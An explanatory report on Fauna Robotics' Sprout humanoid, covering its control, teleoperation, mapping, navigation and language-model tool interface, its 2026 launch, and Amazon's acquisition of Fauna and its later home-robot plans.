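Fauna's engineers applied this training to every posture but only to "certain transitions", and they do not say which ones they left out. This matters for safety because a child may well be leaning on the robot or holding its hand when it starts to get up.

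Compliance also makes some useful tasks harder. A fridge door, for example, has a magnetic seal that takes a firm pull to break. Joint readings alone make it hard to distinguish the door's resistance from a person pulling on the arm, and the policy is trained to give way to a person. A developer could train a stiffer policy for opening doors, but Sprout would lose some of the protection that makes it suitable for use around people.

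Fauna has not published Sprout's walking speed, the strongest push it can withstand or how often it falls. An Associated Press reporter who tried the robot found that it walked slowly but steadily on uneven ground, according to the account carried by The Star. Fauna said at launch that Sprout could jump, dance and wave. The most doubtful claim is heise online's report that Sprout could climb stairs as delivered. Fauna's technical paper does not mention stair climbing and lists vision-guided walking as a future feature. Without visual guidance, a robot can manage some steps by feel, but it cannot aim its foot at a step it has not yet touched. Stair climbing would be a real advance over Astro, so the claim needs better evidence than one sentence in a news report.

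### Steering with a headset

Fauna supplies an application called Embody for Meta's Quest virtual-reality headsets. The headset tracks the wearer's pose and sends it to the robot, which sends back video and signals that the wearer can feel. Because an adult has a different shape from the robot, which is 107 centimetres tall, the software has to convert the wearer's pose into one for the robot.

Embody first estimates the wearer's arm length, torso height and comfortable squatting range, then scales the position of each wrist relative to the pelvis. If the wearer's arm is 72 centimetres long and Sprout's is 48, the scale is two-thirds, so a hand 60 centimetres in front of the wearer puts the gripper 40 centimetres in front of the robot.

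The software converts height with a straight-line rule:

h = h_min + (h_max − h_min) × (u − u_crouch)/(u_stand − u_crouch)

Here u is the wearer's current height, u_stand and u_crouch are the wearer's standing and crouching heights from the calibration, and h_min and h_max are the robot's lowest and highest positions. A wearer halfway into a squat puts Sprout halfway between its limits. Because the calibration uses the wearer's comfortable range, a person with stiff knees can still command the robot's deepest crouch.

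Inverse kinematics software calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper in a target position. It searches for angles that keep three penalties small, one for a gripper in the wrong place, one for a gripper at the wrong angle, and one for large or awkward joint movements. The last penalty is important when the arm is almost straight, because a small movement of the hand can then require a sudden large turn at the elbow. To avoid that jerk, the software allows the gripper to be slightly out of place.

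The walking policy moves the rest of the body to match the tilt and height the wearer sets. It measures tilt against the direction of gravity, so a command to lean forward by 20 degrees produces the same lean on a ramp as on a flat floor. The wearer can make Sprout squat and bend to pick up keys or a sheet of paper from the ground, or switch it to kneeling or sitting and control only its upper body. The policy keeps Sprout balanced throughout, so the wearer doesn't have to think about where to put its feet.

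Teleoperation is probably the most useful part of the first software kit for anyone who wants Sprout to handle objects.

### Turning demonstrations and mistakes into training data

Teleoperation can eventually lead to autonomy, because recordings of the operator's actions can be used to train a policy to imitate them. Embody records stereo camera images 30 times a second, commands 50 times a second, and the state of the joints 125 times a second. The operator presses a button to mark the useful parts, which keeps failed attempts out of the training data.

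The simplest way to use these recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what the operator would do in each situation. But a good operator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. If the network moves the gripper slightly too far to the left, the camera view no longer matches any demonstration, which makes the next mistake more likely, and the errors build up.

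A rough calculation shows that a robot that recovers from mistakes spends far fewer steps going wrong. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and T the number of steps. If mistakes are rare and the robot can never recover from one, it spends an average of about εT²/2 steps going wrong. If it recovers at once, the average is εT. A 20-second task at 50 commands a second has 1,000 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the average is about 50 steps without recovery and 0.1 with immediate recovery.

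Fauna's system collects examples of recovery with a version of DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The learned policy controls the robot while an operator watches through the headset. When the policy begins to fail, the operator pauses it. Embody then displays "ghost" controllers that mark the pose in which the robot stopped. The operator lines up the real controllers with the ghosts, takes over from that pose and completes the task. Without this alignment, the robot's arms would jump to wherever the operator's hands were and spoil the recording.

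The software stores the correction with a record of what the policy did before it. Developers add both to the original demonstrations, retrain the network and repeat. Each round adds examples from situations where the current policy fails, which are usually more useful than another perfect demonstration. But a person has to watch the robot while it works, and pausing it only helps if the problem can wait, as with a poor grip on a toy block but not a glass that is already falling.

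Fauna shipped these tools without a trained policy for handling objects. Its engineers list autonomous manipulation among the capabilities they could add later through software updates. They report no household task that Sprout learned from demonstrations, so it is unknown how many demonstrations a task such as clearing toys from a floor would need. Brooks's objection about touch also applies to these recordings. However, the joint readings may give an indirect sense of contact, which might be enough for a gripper that only opens and closes.

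### Estimating position

To walk to another room, Sprout has to know where it is. A wheeled robot can estimate its position quite well by counting wheel turns. A walking robot's measurements are less reliable because its feet slip, land unevenly and leave the ground at every step, and its camera shakes with its body.

Sprout estimates its position and speed with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that combines imperfect measurements and gives more weight to the more certain ones. The filter uses data from the stereo camera and the inertial sensor, along with an estimate of speed that the walking policy produces from the joint movements. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, the filter uses that as well. It produces a new estimate 50 times a second, together with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

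For example, suppose the camera indicates that Sprout has moved 10 centimetres, with a typical error of 1 centimetre, and the legs indicate 13 centimetres, with a typical error of 2. The filter weights each measurement by one over the square of its error, so the camera gets four times the weight of the legs. The combined estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 13)/5, or 10.6 centimetres. If the two errors are independent, the estimate's typical error is about 0.9 centimetres, smaller than that of either measurement. The camera's error grows in front of a blank wall, where it has little to track, so the filter gives more weight to the legs and inertial sensor.

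### Building a map from small pieces

Small errors in Sprout's position estimate still add up as it walks, and they would distort a single large map. Fauna's mapping program, Volumetric Mapping, therefore builds many small maps, which the engineers call maplets. It starts a new maplet when Sprout leaves the area of the current one or when the position estimate suddenly jumps.

Each maplet divides space into small cubes and stores each cube's distance to the nearest surface, up to a fixed maximum. The distance is positive in front of the surface and negative behind it, so the surface lies where the distance passes through zero. This format makes noise easy to average out. If three camera measurements put a cube 1, 2 and 3 centimetres in front of a wall, the program can store the average, 2.

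The program treats each maplet as rigid but can move it relative to the others, like photographs laid out on a table. When Sprout returns to a familiar spot, neural networks match the current camera view with an earlier one. If the estimated position is 30 centimetres off after a lap of the office, the error has built up along the way, so the program shifts the maplets slightly until the start and end of the lap meet.

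As evidence, Fauna's engineers report that Volumetric Mapping outperformed RTAB-Map, an established open-source mapping program, in their internal benchmarks while using about 30 percent of its computing power. They do not explain "outperformed", which could refer to the accuracy of the map, the accuracy of the robot's position or the number of familiar places it recognised. They also do not describe the buildings, the number of runs or the settings they used for RTAB-Map. The settings matter because a team is likely to tune its own program to its own robot, and a general-purpose rival may do badly without similar care.

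The saving in computing power is more believable, though small in absolute terms. Volumetric Mapping typically uses a third of one processor core. If that is 30 percent of what RTAB-Map needs, RTAB-Map would use about 1.1 cores, and the saving would be roughly 0.8 of a core, or 6 to 7 percent of the 12 cores in Sprout's Nvidia computer. That leaves a little more room for developers' own programs but does not determine whether the robot can navigate a home.

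### Planning a route

The navigation software turns the map into a grid of free and occupied space. It adds a second layer from live sensor data, so people and recently moved chairs also appear.

A global planner then finds a route from the robot to its destination. It uses Hybrid A*, a version of the search method A* ("A star"). A* scores each possible step by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the steps with the lowest scores first. Hybrid A* also tracks which way the robot is facing, so it avoids routes with turns the robot cannot make.

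A local planner picks a point further along this route and works out a short path to it, normally 10 times a second. At 0.3 metres per second, Sprout would move 3 centimetres between plans. When someone steps in front of the robot, usually only this short path changes. The software recalculates the whole route only if Sprout strays far from it or if a change in the map blocks it.

The final step converts the path into a walking command, using a method called pure pursuit, in which the robot steers along an arc towards a point a little way ahead. In the standard form of the method, the curvature of the arc is

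κ = 2y/L²

where L is the distance to the point and y is how far it lies to one side. For a point 50 centimetres away and 10 centimetres to the left, κ is 0.8 per metre, which is a circle with a radius of 1.25 metres. At 0.3 metres per second, Sprout would have to turn left at about 14 degrees per second. The software sends that speed and turning rate to the walking policy.

The planners can avoid only what the sensors detect. In January, Sprout kicked a table wheel that was missing from the grid because it was in the robot's blind spot. The walking policy has no camera input as a second check. Sprout stayed upright because its training had included unexpected disturbances.

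### Speech, lights and tools for a language model

Sprout listens continuously for the phrase "hey robot". When it detects the phrase, it normally starts a speech recogniser, which turns what the person says next into text. A large language model can then interpret the text and choose what the robot should do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. Fauna integrated the software most closely with two outside providers, Deepgram for recognition and ElevenLabs for the voice. Developers who want to process speech on the robot can use Nvidia's Riva software, though this puts more load on its computer.

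A language model only produces text, so it needs a way to move the robot. Fauna provides this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. The robot gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the model can call by name. The model can use them to change the robot's posture, make it nod, shake its head, or offer a high-five or handshake, find its location, and send it to a point on the map. The available gestures depend on the robot's posture. After each call, the model receives the result and selects the next step.

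The model never controls the joints directly. If it commands an unsuitable movement, such as dancing while the robot is on its knees, the state machine can reject the command or take the robot through a proper transition first. This safeguard is a strong argument for keeping the components separate, as Fauna does, because language models sometimes make confident mistakes. But the state machine checks only whether a movement is physically acceptable, so it would not stop a model from sending Sprout to the wrong room.

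Another component controls the lights, eyebrows, sounds and gestures. The lights on the face spin while the language model is working, which shows people that the robot has heard them. If a motor gets too hot, Sprout beeps and pulses orange. The software can blend several expressions, but warnings take priority, so a friendly animation cannot hide a fault.

Fauna's engineers write in the technical paper that the platform "does not provide a turnkey conversational agent for autonomous operation". Their diagram of the software includes a reasoning engine, a memory and a module for social context, but they note that the first developer kit contained none of these. A buyer who wanted Sprout to remember a child's name, or to detect that two people were talking to each other rather than to it, had to build that ability.

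The company's publicity was less clear about this. Fauna Robotics advertised a robot that "supports autonomy out-of-the-box", and Cochran told Oitzman that developers would get voice interaction out of the box too. But in a launch post for Fauna, Cochran listed only movement, perception, navigation and expression as working immediately, and described manipulation, task planning and voice interfaces as things for developers to explore. The statements are compatible if "voice interaction" means the parts for it. Sprout did not hold a conversation when switched on, but Fauna included a worked example in which a language model steers the robot from spoken commands, so a competent programmer could probably have had it walking to places on request fairly quickly.

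### "Go and look in the break-room fridge"

During its demonstration for the Associated Press, Fauna described a mission like this, in which Sprout goes to check what is in the office refrigerator. The reporter did not explain how the robot received the order or who opened the door. If the order were spoken, the software that Fauna shipped would handle it roughly as follows.

1. Before anyone gives the order, Sprout has to explore the office so that the software can build a map. A developer also has to connect the words "break-room fridge" to a position on it, since Fauna describes a tool for sending the robot to a point but no list of named places.
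2. A person says "hey robot" and gives the order. The speech recogniser turns it into text and passes it to a language model that the developer has chosen and set up.
3. The model reads the list of tools. If Sprout is sitting, the model asks for the walking posture, and the state machine runs the transition that makes the robot stand up.
4. The model looks up the position of the fridge and sends it to the navigation software as a destination. The global planner finds a route, and the local planner adjusts the next stretch of it 10 times a second.
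5. The path-following program turns that stretch into a command, such as walking forward at 0.3 metres per second while turning left at 14 degrees per second.
6. The walking policy combines the command with the latest joint and balance readings and produces new targets for the joints. The main computer sends them over an Ethernet cable to the small processors that run the motors.
7. Those processors compare each joint's actual position with its target, calculate a torque within the safety limits and drive the motor. The joints move, the sensors measure the result, and steps 4 to 7 repeat until Sprout reaches the fridge.
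8. The door is closed, and Fauna supplies no tool for opening it. A colleague can open it, an operator can take over with a headset, or the developer can train a policy from demonstrations and make it available to the language model as a new tool.
9. Fauna's published list also has no tool for identifying objects. The developer has to write one that sends the camera image to a model able to interpret pictures. The language model can then compose an answer, and Sprout speaks it.

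Sprout could therefore walk by itself, but the buyer had to supply most of the understanding at the start of the task and nearly all of the useful work at the end. Image-reading models were easy to obtain in 2026, so step 9 mainly requires connecting software. Opening the door is much harder, because the robot must pull firmly while keeping its balance, and its arm may block its view of the handle. Even with the door open, Sprout would have trouble seeing the upper shelves of a tall fridge.

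### The January demonstration and the missing success rates

Cochran and Merel showed Sprout to the Associated Press in mid-January 2026, probably on the 14th, the date of the agency's photograph in Fortune. Fauna employees and the reporter took turns piloting it with a video-game controller, a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. The reporter's turn is evidence that a newcomer can steer the robot, at least with experts nearby.

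The incident is weaker evidence of autonomy, because the robot was in its makers' office, which it had already mapped, and people were steering it for much of the time. It is unclear from the published account whether a person or the navigation software ordered the sharp turn that ended at the table wheel. If the software ordered it, Sprout avoided the person but not the wheel. If a pilot did, the incident is no evidence of how well the robot plans its own route. Either way, the recovery counts in favour of the walking policy.

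Fauna's technical paper gives no success rate for any task. It does not report how often Sprout reaches its destination, how far it walks between falls, how many spoken orders it carries out correctly or how often an operator manages to pick something up with the robot. The mapping benchmark is the paper's only comparison with another system.

It is understandable that Fauna gave no success rates for chores, since it was describing a platform and those rates depend largely on software that buyers had yet to write. But walking, navigation and teleoperation came with the robot, and Fauna could have measured all three. Without figures, nobody outside the company can compare Sprout fairly with another robot or judge how close it was to being useful in a home, though their absence is not evidence that it performs badly.

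Success rates are especially important for software made of many components. If a task has eight stages and each independently works 98 percent of the time, the whole task works only 85 percent of the time (0.98⁸). A household that asked for ten such tasks a day would see one or two failures daily, on average. That might be tolerable if the robot only fails to find the fridge, but not if it falls over beside a toddler.

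A few good demonstrations cannot rule out failure rates of this size. A robot that fails one time in 20 has a 60 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester would need about 300 consecutive successes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A laboratory with its own Sprout could complete that test in 15 days at 20 trips to the fridge a day.

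## Sprout's launch and the sale to Amazon, January to March 2026

Fauna announced Sprout on 27 January 2026 and began selling it the same day, as the $50,000 Creator Edition, to people who program robots. Most other makers of humanoids planned to start in factories and warehouses and reach homes later. The Associated Press's launch story, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), gave Tesla's Optimus and Boston Dynamics' Atlas as examples. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, planned to use Atlas in car manufacturing by 2028.

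Cochran told the agency he believed Fauna was "the first American company to be actively shipping robots as a developer platform". That could be true only of humanoids, because Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts company, has sold its four-legged robot Spot with programming tools since 2020.

Cochran was delivering the first Sprouts by hand, which suggests that there were few of them. Fauna has not published its sales. If each of its 50 employees cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a plausible figure for engineers in New York, the total was $12.5 million a year. To cover that, Fauna would have needed to sell 250 robots a year at full price, even before paying for parts. At that rate of spending, the roughly $30 million from investors would last a little over two years, and Fauna had been spending it since early 2025. The company probably still had money in March 2026, but it would have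 had to raise more before long.

### The first customers

In its launch announcement, Fauna Robotics named four early customers: Disney, Boston Dynamics, the University of California San Diego and New York University. It said they were exploring uses in retail, entertainment and home services, but did not specify which customer was exploring which use.

Only NYU described its own use for Sprout. Ludovic Righetti, an engineering professor there, hoped the robot would solve problems in reasoning and in "locomanipulation", moving around and handling objects at the same time. He also thought that a smaller, safer robot would give students, including undergraduates, the confidence to experiment. *New York's Fauna Robotics Emerges from Stealth with Sprout*, a notice from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, confirmed that NYU was among the first institutions doing research with the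 robot.

Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, told the Associated Press that a buyer could unpack Sprout and walk it around right away. "If you squint," he said, you could see people welcoming a robot like it into their homes. His praise carries some weight because Boston Dynamics also makes humanoids, but he named no application, and his company may simply have wanted to study the machine.

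Disney and UC San Diego gave no public reason for their interest. Sprout's small size and expressive eyebrows may have appealed to Disney, which builds walking robot characters for its theme parks. It is unclear whether all four customers paid the full $50,000, since Bloomberg later called the recipients "research and development partners". The customer list is decent evidence that laboratories wanted a humanoid that was safe to stand next to, but it shows almost nothing about household demand.

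### The comparison with early personal computers

Fauna was relying on its buyers to find uses for Sprout. Cochran told Oitzman that his model was the personal computer, whose market grew once the Apple II and BASIC let developers write applications. In his launch essay, he predicted that no single company would come up with the breakthrough uses of humanoids. He expected one team to solve a problem in handling objects and publish the solution, so that the next team could try something harder.

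The history mostly supports him. BASIC dates from 1964, but the turning point came in 1977, when ordinary people could buy a computer with it built in. Two years later, Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston, two programmers outside Apple, produced VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, and businesses began buying Apple IIs to run it. Outsiders can find a use that the manufacturer has missed. But for that to happen with Sprout, several things that were true of the Apple II would have to become true of Sprout too.

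The machine has to be cheap enough for many people to experiment with. Sprout costs $50,000, roughly seven times as much as the basic Apple II, which sold for $1,298, or about $7,000 in 2026 money. Cochran wrote that the platform had to be "accessible, affordable, and durable" and that he wanted "tinkerers" as well as researchers to use it. A university can pay for a Sprout with a research grant, but few tinkerers could afford one.

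Developers also need customers. Suppose two programmers spend a year and $400,000 on an application. That comes to $10 per owner if 40,000 people own the machine, roughly the number of Apple IIs sold by the end of 1979, but $2,000 per owner if 200 people do. Fauna's launch announcement described tools for writing applications but no store for selling them. In the early years, most applications would therefore have to come from people with a reason other than sales to write them, such as researchers who want to publish.

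A spreadsheet adds up a column the same way on every Apple II, but a program that picks up toys has to handle different toys, carpets and lighting in every house. Errors that Sprout's developers would have to correct by headset in one home could return in the next. Walking should transfer between homes much better, because every Sprout has the same legs and most floors are flat.

New software also needs hardware that can do the job. The Apple II could already do the arithmetic that the spreadsheet program VisiCalc needed. Sprout has simple grippers, can hold only about a kilogram for long and has no protection against water. Developers could still find uses for it in teaching, entertainment, companionship and light fetching, but a robot that washes dishes would need new hardware.

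A closer precedent is the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels that the Californian company Willow Garage began selling to laboratories in 2010 for $400,000. Researchers taught it to fold towels, very slowly, and shared much of their code. Their work helped spread ROS, the software framework whose successor runs on Sprout, but the PR2 never led to a household product. Sprout costs an eighth as much and arrived when robot learning was far more advanced, so its developers may do better. Still, good shared software seems a more likely early result than an application that persuades people to buy the robot, as VisiCalc did for the Apple II.

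Sacra's *Fauna squeezed between budget and social robots* argued that developers who mainly want a cheap body can buy a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree for around $13,800, while theme parks and other venues can buy robots that are better at putting on a show. Fauna's two answers were a safer body and American production and data handling. The Taipei Times reported that tariffs and security concerns had put some buyers off Chinese hardware, so the second answer probably won Fauna some sales. It gives less support to Cochran's comparison, which depends on large numbers of developers, because most of them will start with whatever they can afford.

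### The sale

Bloomberg reported on 24 March 2026 that Amazon had bought Fauna, and Amazon confirmed it the same day, eight weeks after the launch. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the purchase said it had closed the week before, which would be between 16 and 20 March if it closed on a working day. The 24 March date that some accounts give for the acquisition is the date of the announcement.

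The developer programme is unlikely to have produced much in the seven weeks between Sprout's launch and the sale, so Amazon was not buying a proven application. Seven weeks is also a short time to find a company, inspect it and agree on terms, so the talks may well have begun before the launch. Neither company has said when the talks began.

All of Fauna's roughly 50 employees joined Amazon, including Cochran and Merel. *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids*, Bloomberg's full story as carried by TTNews, reported that they would move from their own office to an Amazon building in the New York area. The company kept its name, and Cochran wrote on LinkedIn, as quoted by The American Bazaar, that it would "proudly operate as Fauna Robotics, an Amazon company". Amazon told Wessling that Fauna would continue to seek new business, so outside researchers could still buy Sprout.

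Fauna joined the Personal Robotics Group, Amazon's unit for consumer robots. The group belonged to the operations division, which runs the warehouses and deliveries, but Amazon had no plan to use Sprout in its operations. It also had not decided how to market the technology to consumers.

Bloomberg's story also credited Sprout with abilities that the January software lacked. It said the robot could hold back-and-forth conversations, form memories over time and answer to the name "Sprout". Fauna's technical paper gave the wake phrase as "hey robot" and said the first developer kit had no memory. Fauna may have updated the software by then, but it is at least as likely that the reporters mistook planned features for finished ones.

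### What Amazon might have paid

Neither company disclosed the price. Amazon's accounts and American merger law give some idea of its size, but neither is precise.

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for January to March, combines acquisitions, investments in private companies and similar items in a single line, which shows a net outflow of $15,408 million. Amazon invested $15.0 billion of this in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leaving about $0.4 billion for everything else. That remainder should include what Amazon paid for Fauna and for Rivr, a delivery-robot company it bought in the same month. Amazon did not mention either company in the report.

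The remainder is a guide to the price, not a ceiling. Because the line is a net figure, any money that Amazon received from selling investments makes it smaller. In the same quarter of 2025, it showed a net inflow of $48 million. The line also leaves out several things a buyer might provide:

- Amazon shares given to Fauna's owners
- payments postponed to a later quarter
- bonuses for employees who stay, which companies usually record as pay
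- a sum equal to the cash that Fauna already had in the bank

Goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets an accountant can identify, such as equipment and patents, gives a second clue. The first-quarter results from Amazon (2026) show that its goodwill rose by $176 million, from $23,273 million to $23,449 million. All the quarter's acquisitions contributed to this increase. Exchange rates also affect goodwill, and they reduced the value of Amazon's foreign operations that quarter, so the acquisitions may have added somewhat more than $176 million.

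Based on both figures, Amazon appears to have paid tens of millions of dollars for Fauna, or perhaps a few hundred million. A price close to the $775 million it paid for Kiva in 2012 is hard to reconcile with these figures. Fauna's share cannot be separated from Rivr's in the accounts.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of large acquisitions, then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. The Commission adjusts the thresholds every year, and the new ones took effect on 17 February 2026, about a month before Amazon completed the purchase (Federal Register, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*, companies had to report any deal worth more than $535.5 million, and deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million if the companies also met size tests. WilmerHale's *2026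 HSR Threshold* (2026) lists those tests as $267.8 million for the larger company and $26.8 million for the smaller.

Amazon easily meets the larger size threshold, but Fauna may have been too small to meet the smaller one, which is $26.8 million in annual sales or assets. Fauna would have had to sell 536 robots in a year to reach that level of sales. Its assets would have fallen below the threshold once it had spent a little over $3 million of its investors' money on wages and other running costs. If Fauna was too small, Amazon could have paid up to $535.5 million without notifying the government. Notifications are also confidential, so the lack of a public filing isn't evidence of a low price.

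If the deal needed notification, the companies would have had to file by about 18 February to close by 20 March, unless the agencies ended the waiting period early. Filing by then, only three weeks after the launch, would make it very likely that talks began before the launch.

### Why Amazon bought Fauna

Amazon explained the acquisition mostly as a way to learn. It told Wessling that it was taking a "measured approach" to finding out what personal robots could do, and that it was eager to learn from Sprout's users. Continuing to sell Sprout fits that explanation. Amazon could have learned a good deal by buying ten Sprouts for $500,000, but owning the company also gives it control over the next design and a closer view of customers' problems.

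Amazon's ownership could also make those customers less open with Fauna. Boston Dynamics makes robots of its own, and Disney competes with Amazon in streaming video. Either company might have discussed an unfinished idea with a startup of 50 people but not with Amazon. University researchers have less reason to worry, since they intend to publish their work anyway.

Amazon also mentioned safety, but only in passing, when a spokesperson said the company was excited about Fauna's vision of "capable, safe, and fun robots for everyone". Fauna had described its own mission in almost the same words in January, so the statement is weak evidence of Amazon's motives. Wessling made the safety argument more fully, pointing out that Sprout's safety features are uncommon in industrial humanoids. Amazon knew a great deal about warehouse robots, but Astro's engineers had found that little of that knowledge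 was useful for robots around toddlers.

Another explanation is that Amazon wanted the team. Amazon has not given this as a reason, but it can be inferred from the fact that everyone at Fauna joined Amazon. Fauna's engineers had a rarer skill than robotics staff in general, since they had built a walking humanoid in about two years and got it ready to sell. Amazon was not looking for general robotics staff. Euronews' *Amazon acquires Swiss robotics startup to test its machines for ‘doorstep delivery’* (2026) reported that Amazon cut 100 jobs in its robotics division that March, after laying off 16,000 office workers in January. However, Amazon kept Sprout on sale, whereas a buyer that wants only the people usually shuts down the product.

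The most ambitious theory comes from Sacra's *Sprout as Alexa Physical Endpoint*. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, already takes requests in many homes but can act only through other devices. With a robot body, it could carry out some requests itself. Amazon could also lower Sprout's price and bundle it with Echo speakers, Ring security products and Prime membership, whereas most startups have to build both the robot and the consumer software from scratch.

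The speech side of this would be fairly easy, because Sprout's modular software lets a programmer replace the speech recogniser and the language model. The main obstacle is physical work, such as gripping a cup, which Alexa would not help with. If it could only talk, Sprout would have to compete with a cheap speaker, as Jibo did. Amazon's statement did not mention Alexa, and the closest it came was a reference to the trust its "retail and devices businesses" had earned in the home.

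The best explanation for the acquisition is that Amazon wanted both the team and its two years of design work. Amazon could not have got these by ordering robots, and they would be useful whether or not the eventual product looked like Sprout.

### Rivr, the other robot company Amazon bought that month

Amazon's purchase of Rivr, a Zurich maker of delivery robots, became public on 19 March. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires last-mile delivery robot startup Rivr* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the deal had closed earlier that week. If Bloomberg's sources were right about Fauna, Amazon completed both purchases in the same week.

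Rivr's robot, the Rivr Two, has four legs with wheels on the ends. It rolls along the pavement at up to 14 kilometres an hour and uses its legs to climb stairs, which stop most delivery robots. It carries more than 60 pounds (27 kilograms) in a compartment. Wessling (2026) reported in *Amazon acquires robotic doorstep delivery provider RIVR* that Rivr had tried its robots on the streets of Austin, Texas, with the parcel firm Veho, and in Zurich with the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com.

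Amazon's industrial fund had already invested in Rivr, joining its seed round in 2024. Bezos Expeditions, the family office of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, led that $22 million round (Nugent, 2026, *Amazon buys ETH robotics spinout Rivr*). Amazon also needed a replacement for Scout, the six-wheeled delivery robot it had discontinued in 2022 because it did not meet customers' expectations. Amazon said it bought Rivr to support research, make delivery drivers' work safer and improve the delivery experience.

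The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) interpreted the two purchases as parts of an "end-to-end" collection of robots for the warehouse, delivery and eventually the home. This interpretation has some support. The deals closed within days of each other, both companies joined the operations division, and both work on legged robots that have to cope with buildings designed for people. Engineers from one company could probably help the other with shared problems, such as making a robot recover from a stumble.

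There is otherwise little evidence for a single plan. Amazon gave separate reasons for the two purchases, and no investment by Amazon or Bezos in Fauna is publicly known. In a later job advertisement for the Rivr team, Amazon described the team's work entirely as doorstep delivery. The robots are also poorly matched for delivering parcels together. A Rivr Two could bring a 20-kilogram parcel up the front steps, but Sprout can hold only about 1 kilogram for long and is meant for indoor use. The Next Web's description accurately lists what Amazon owned by the end of March, but the purchases look more like two teams at Amazon solving different problems, with the option of sharing technology later.

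### Doubts about a household Sprout

The main complaint in March was that Amazon had not explained its plans. Wessling asked whether Amazon would turn Sprout into a home robot or use what it learned from Fauna to build something else, and pointed out that it had not had much luck with home robots. Amazon's only answer was the "measured approach". Caution was sensible after its confident predictions for Astro. But Amazon named no product, date or price, so it could do nothing, or almost anything else, without contradicting that answer.

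Humanoid Guide's *Fauna Robotics Unveils Sprout 29 DOF Humanoid Developer Platform* cautioned that Fauna had not yet given details of safety certifications or how the robot limits its force. Fauna's technical paper describes the force limits but does not report any certification.

The Associated Press had already raised the broadest doubt at the launch by recalling what had happened to the earlier robot makers Jibo, Anki and iRobot. Cochran replied that there had been "a lot of really brilliant attempts" but "the technology wasn't quite there". He thought it was now possible to build a companion that was delightful to be around and could move through a home in a way no earlier machine could.

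He was right that legged robots had improved greatly since Jibo. But Jibo had failed because of its price and Anki because it lacked steady income, and better motors and neural networks don't solve either problem on their own. The sale to Amazon did more to solve the income problem, since Fauna no longer had to live on robot sales or find new investors. However, Fauna now depended on Amazon's willingness to keep funding it, and Amazon had already shut down Scout and the business version of Astro.

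## Fauna inside Amazon and its rivals, April to December 2026

Amazon had not announced a successor to Astro by November 2026. International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026) reported on 9 November that the company had not disclosed what its next home robot would look like, which chores it would do or when customers could buy it. But Amazon's job listings describe a household robot in some detail. Most of these listings survive as copies on other job boards, some of them undated. They describe what Amazon wanted to build, which may differ from what it has built.

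### The Personal Robotics Group

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, said that Amazon was rebuilding its home-robot work around Fauna and a new personal robotics team. It said that the Personal Robotics Group included staff from Lab126, the Amazon laboratory behind the Kindle and the Echo. It also said that Amazon had moved much of the Astro team onto the project earlier in the year and brought in Luca Carlone, a roboticist at MIT. International Business Times repeated another outlet's finding that Amazon's listings included the phrase "new-to-world robot product". The two items appeared on the same day and may draw on the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

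Amazon's own advertisements confirm that it is developing a household robot. One job listing, *Applied Scientist, Personal Robotics Group*, is for a position in Sunnyvale, California, writing software that lets a robot operate by itself in homes "alongside family members". International Business Times described a listing in very similar terms that Amazon had since taken down. In an advertisement for Fauna, Amazon described "a domestic robot" that would find its way around and handle objects.

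The claim about the Astro team is only partly confirmed. In a listing for an industrial designer, Amazon called the Personal Robotics Group "the team behind Amazon Astro", so the group working on its next robots also made the last one. The listing does not show how many engineers changed projects, or when. The group is also older than Newsroom America suggested. Amazon was recruiting under the group's name on 10 February, six weeks before it confirmed the purchase of Fauna.

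MIT lists Carlone as an associate professor and an Amazon Scholar, a title for academics who work for Amazon, usually part-time, while keeping their university posts. His page does not list which part of Amazon he works with. His specialism closely fits the Personal Robotics Group's listings, but the newsletter is the only evidence for his role there.

The phrase "new-to-world" is the hardest to confirm because it does not appear in the Amazon listings described here, though Amazon may have used it in a listing it later removed. Companies usually use it for a product that creates a new category. That would fit something more ambitious than a cheaper Sprout, but the phrase is too vague to support much more than that.

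### Maps that include rooms and objects

The group's listings and Carlone's research both deal with a gap in Sprout's January software. Sprout could use its map to avoid a refrigerator but not to recognise one, so a developer had to mark the refrigerator's position by hand.

Amazon wanted its applied scientist to combine "metric-semantic mapping" with "semantic scene graphs". A metric map records where surfaces are, and a semantic one also records what they belong to. A typical system builds the combined map in this order:

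1. The robot maps the shapes around it, much as Sprout does.
2. A neural network labels the camera image, marking some pixels as "cup" and others as "table".
3. The software projects those labels onto the map and groups neighbouring points with the same label into objects.
4. It stores the objects, rooms and people as points in a graph, with links such as "the cup is on the table" and "the table is in the kitchen".

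When someone asks for the cup in the kitchen, a language model can look up the kitchen, follow the links to the cups in it and send the robot to the right coordinates. Amazon also asked for "4D" understanding, which adds time to the three dimensions of space, so the robot could record that the cup was on the table at breakfast and in the sink an hour later.

Such a map goes out of date whenever someone tidies up. If each object has a 10 percent chance of having moved since the robot last saw it, the map will be right about all three objects needed for a chore only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The robot still has to look for things and needs a hand that can pick them up.

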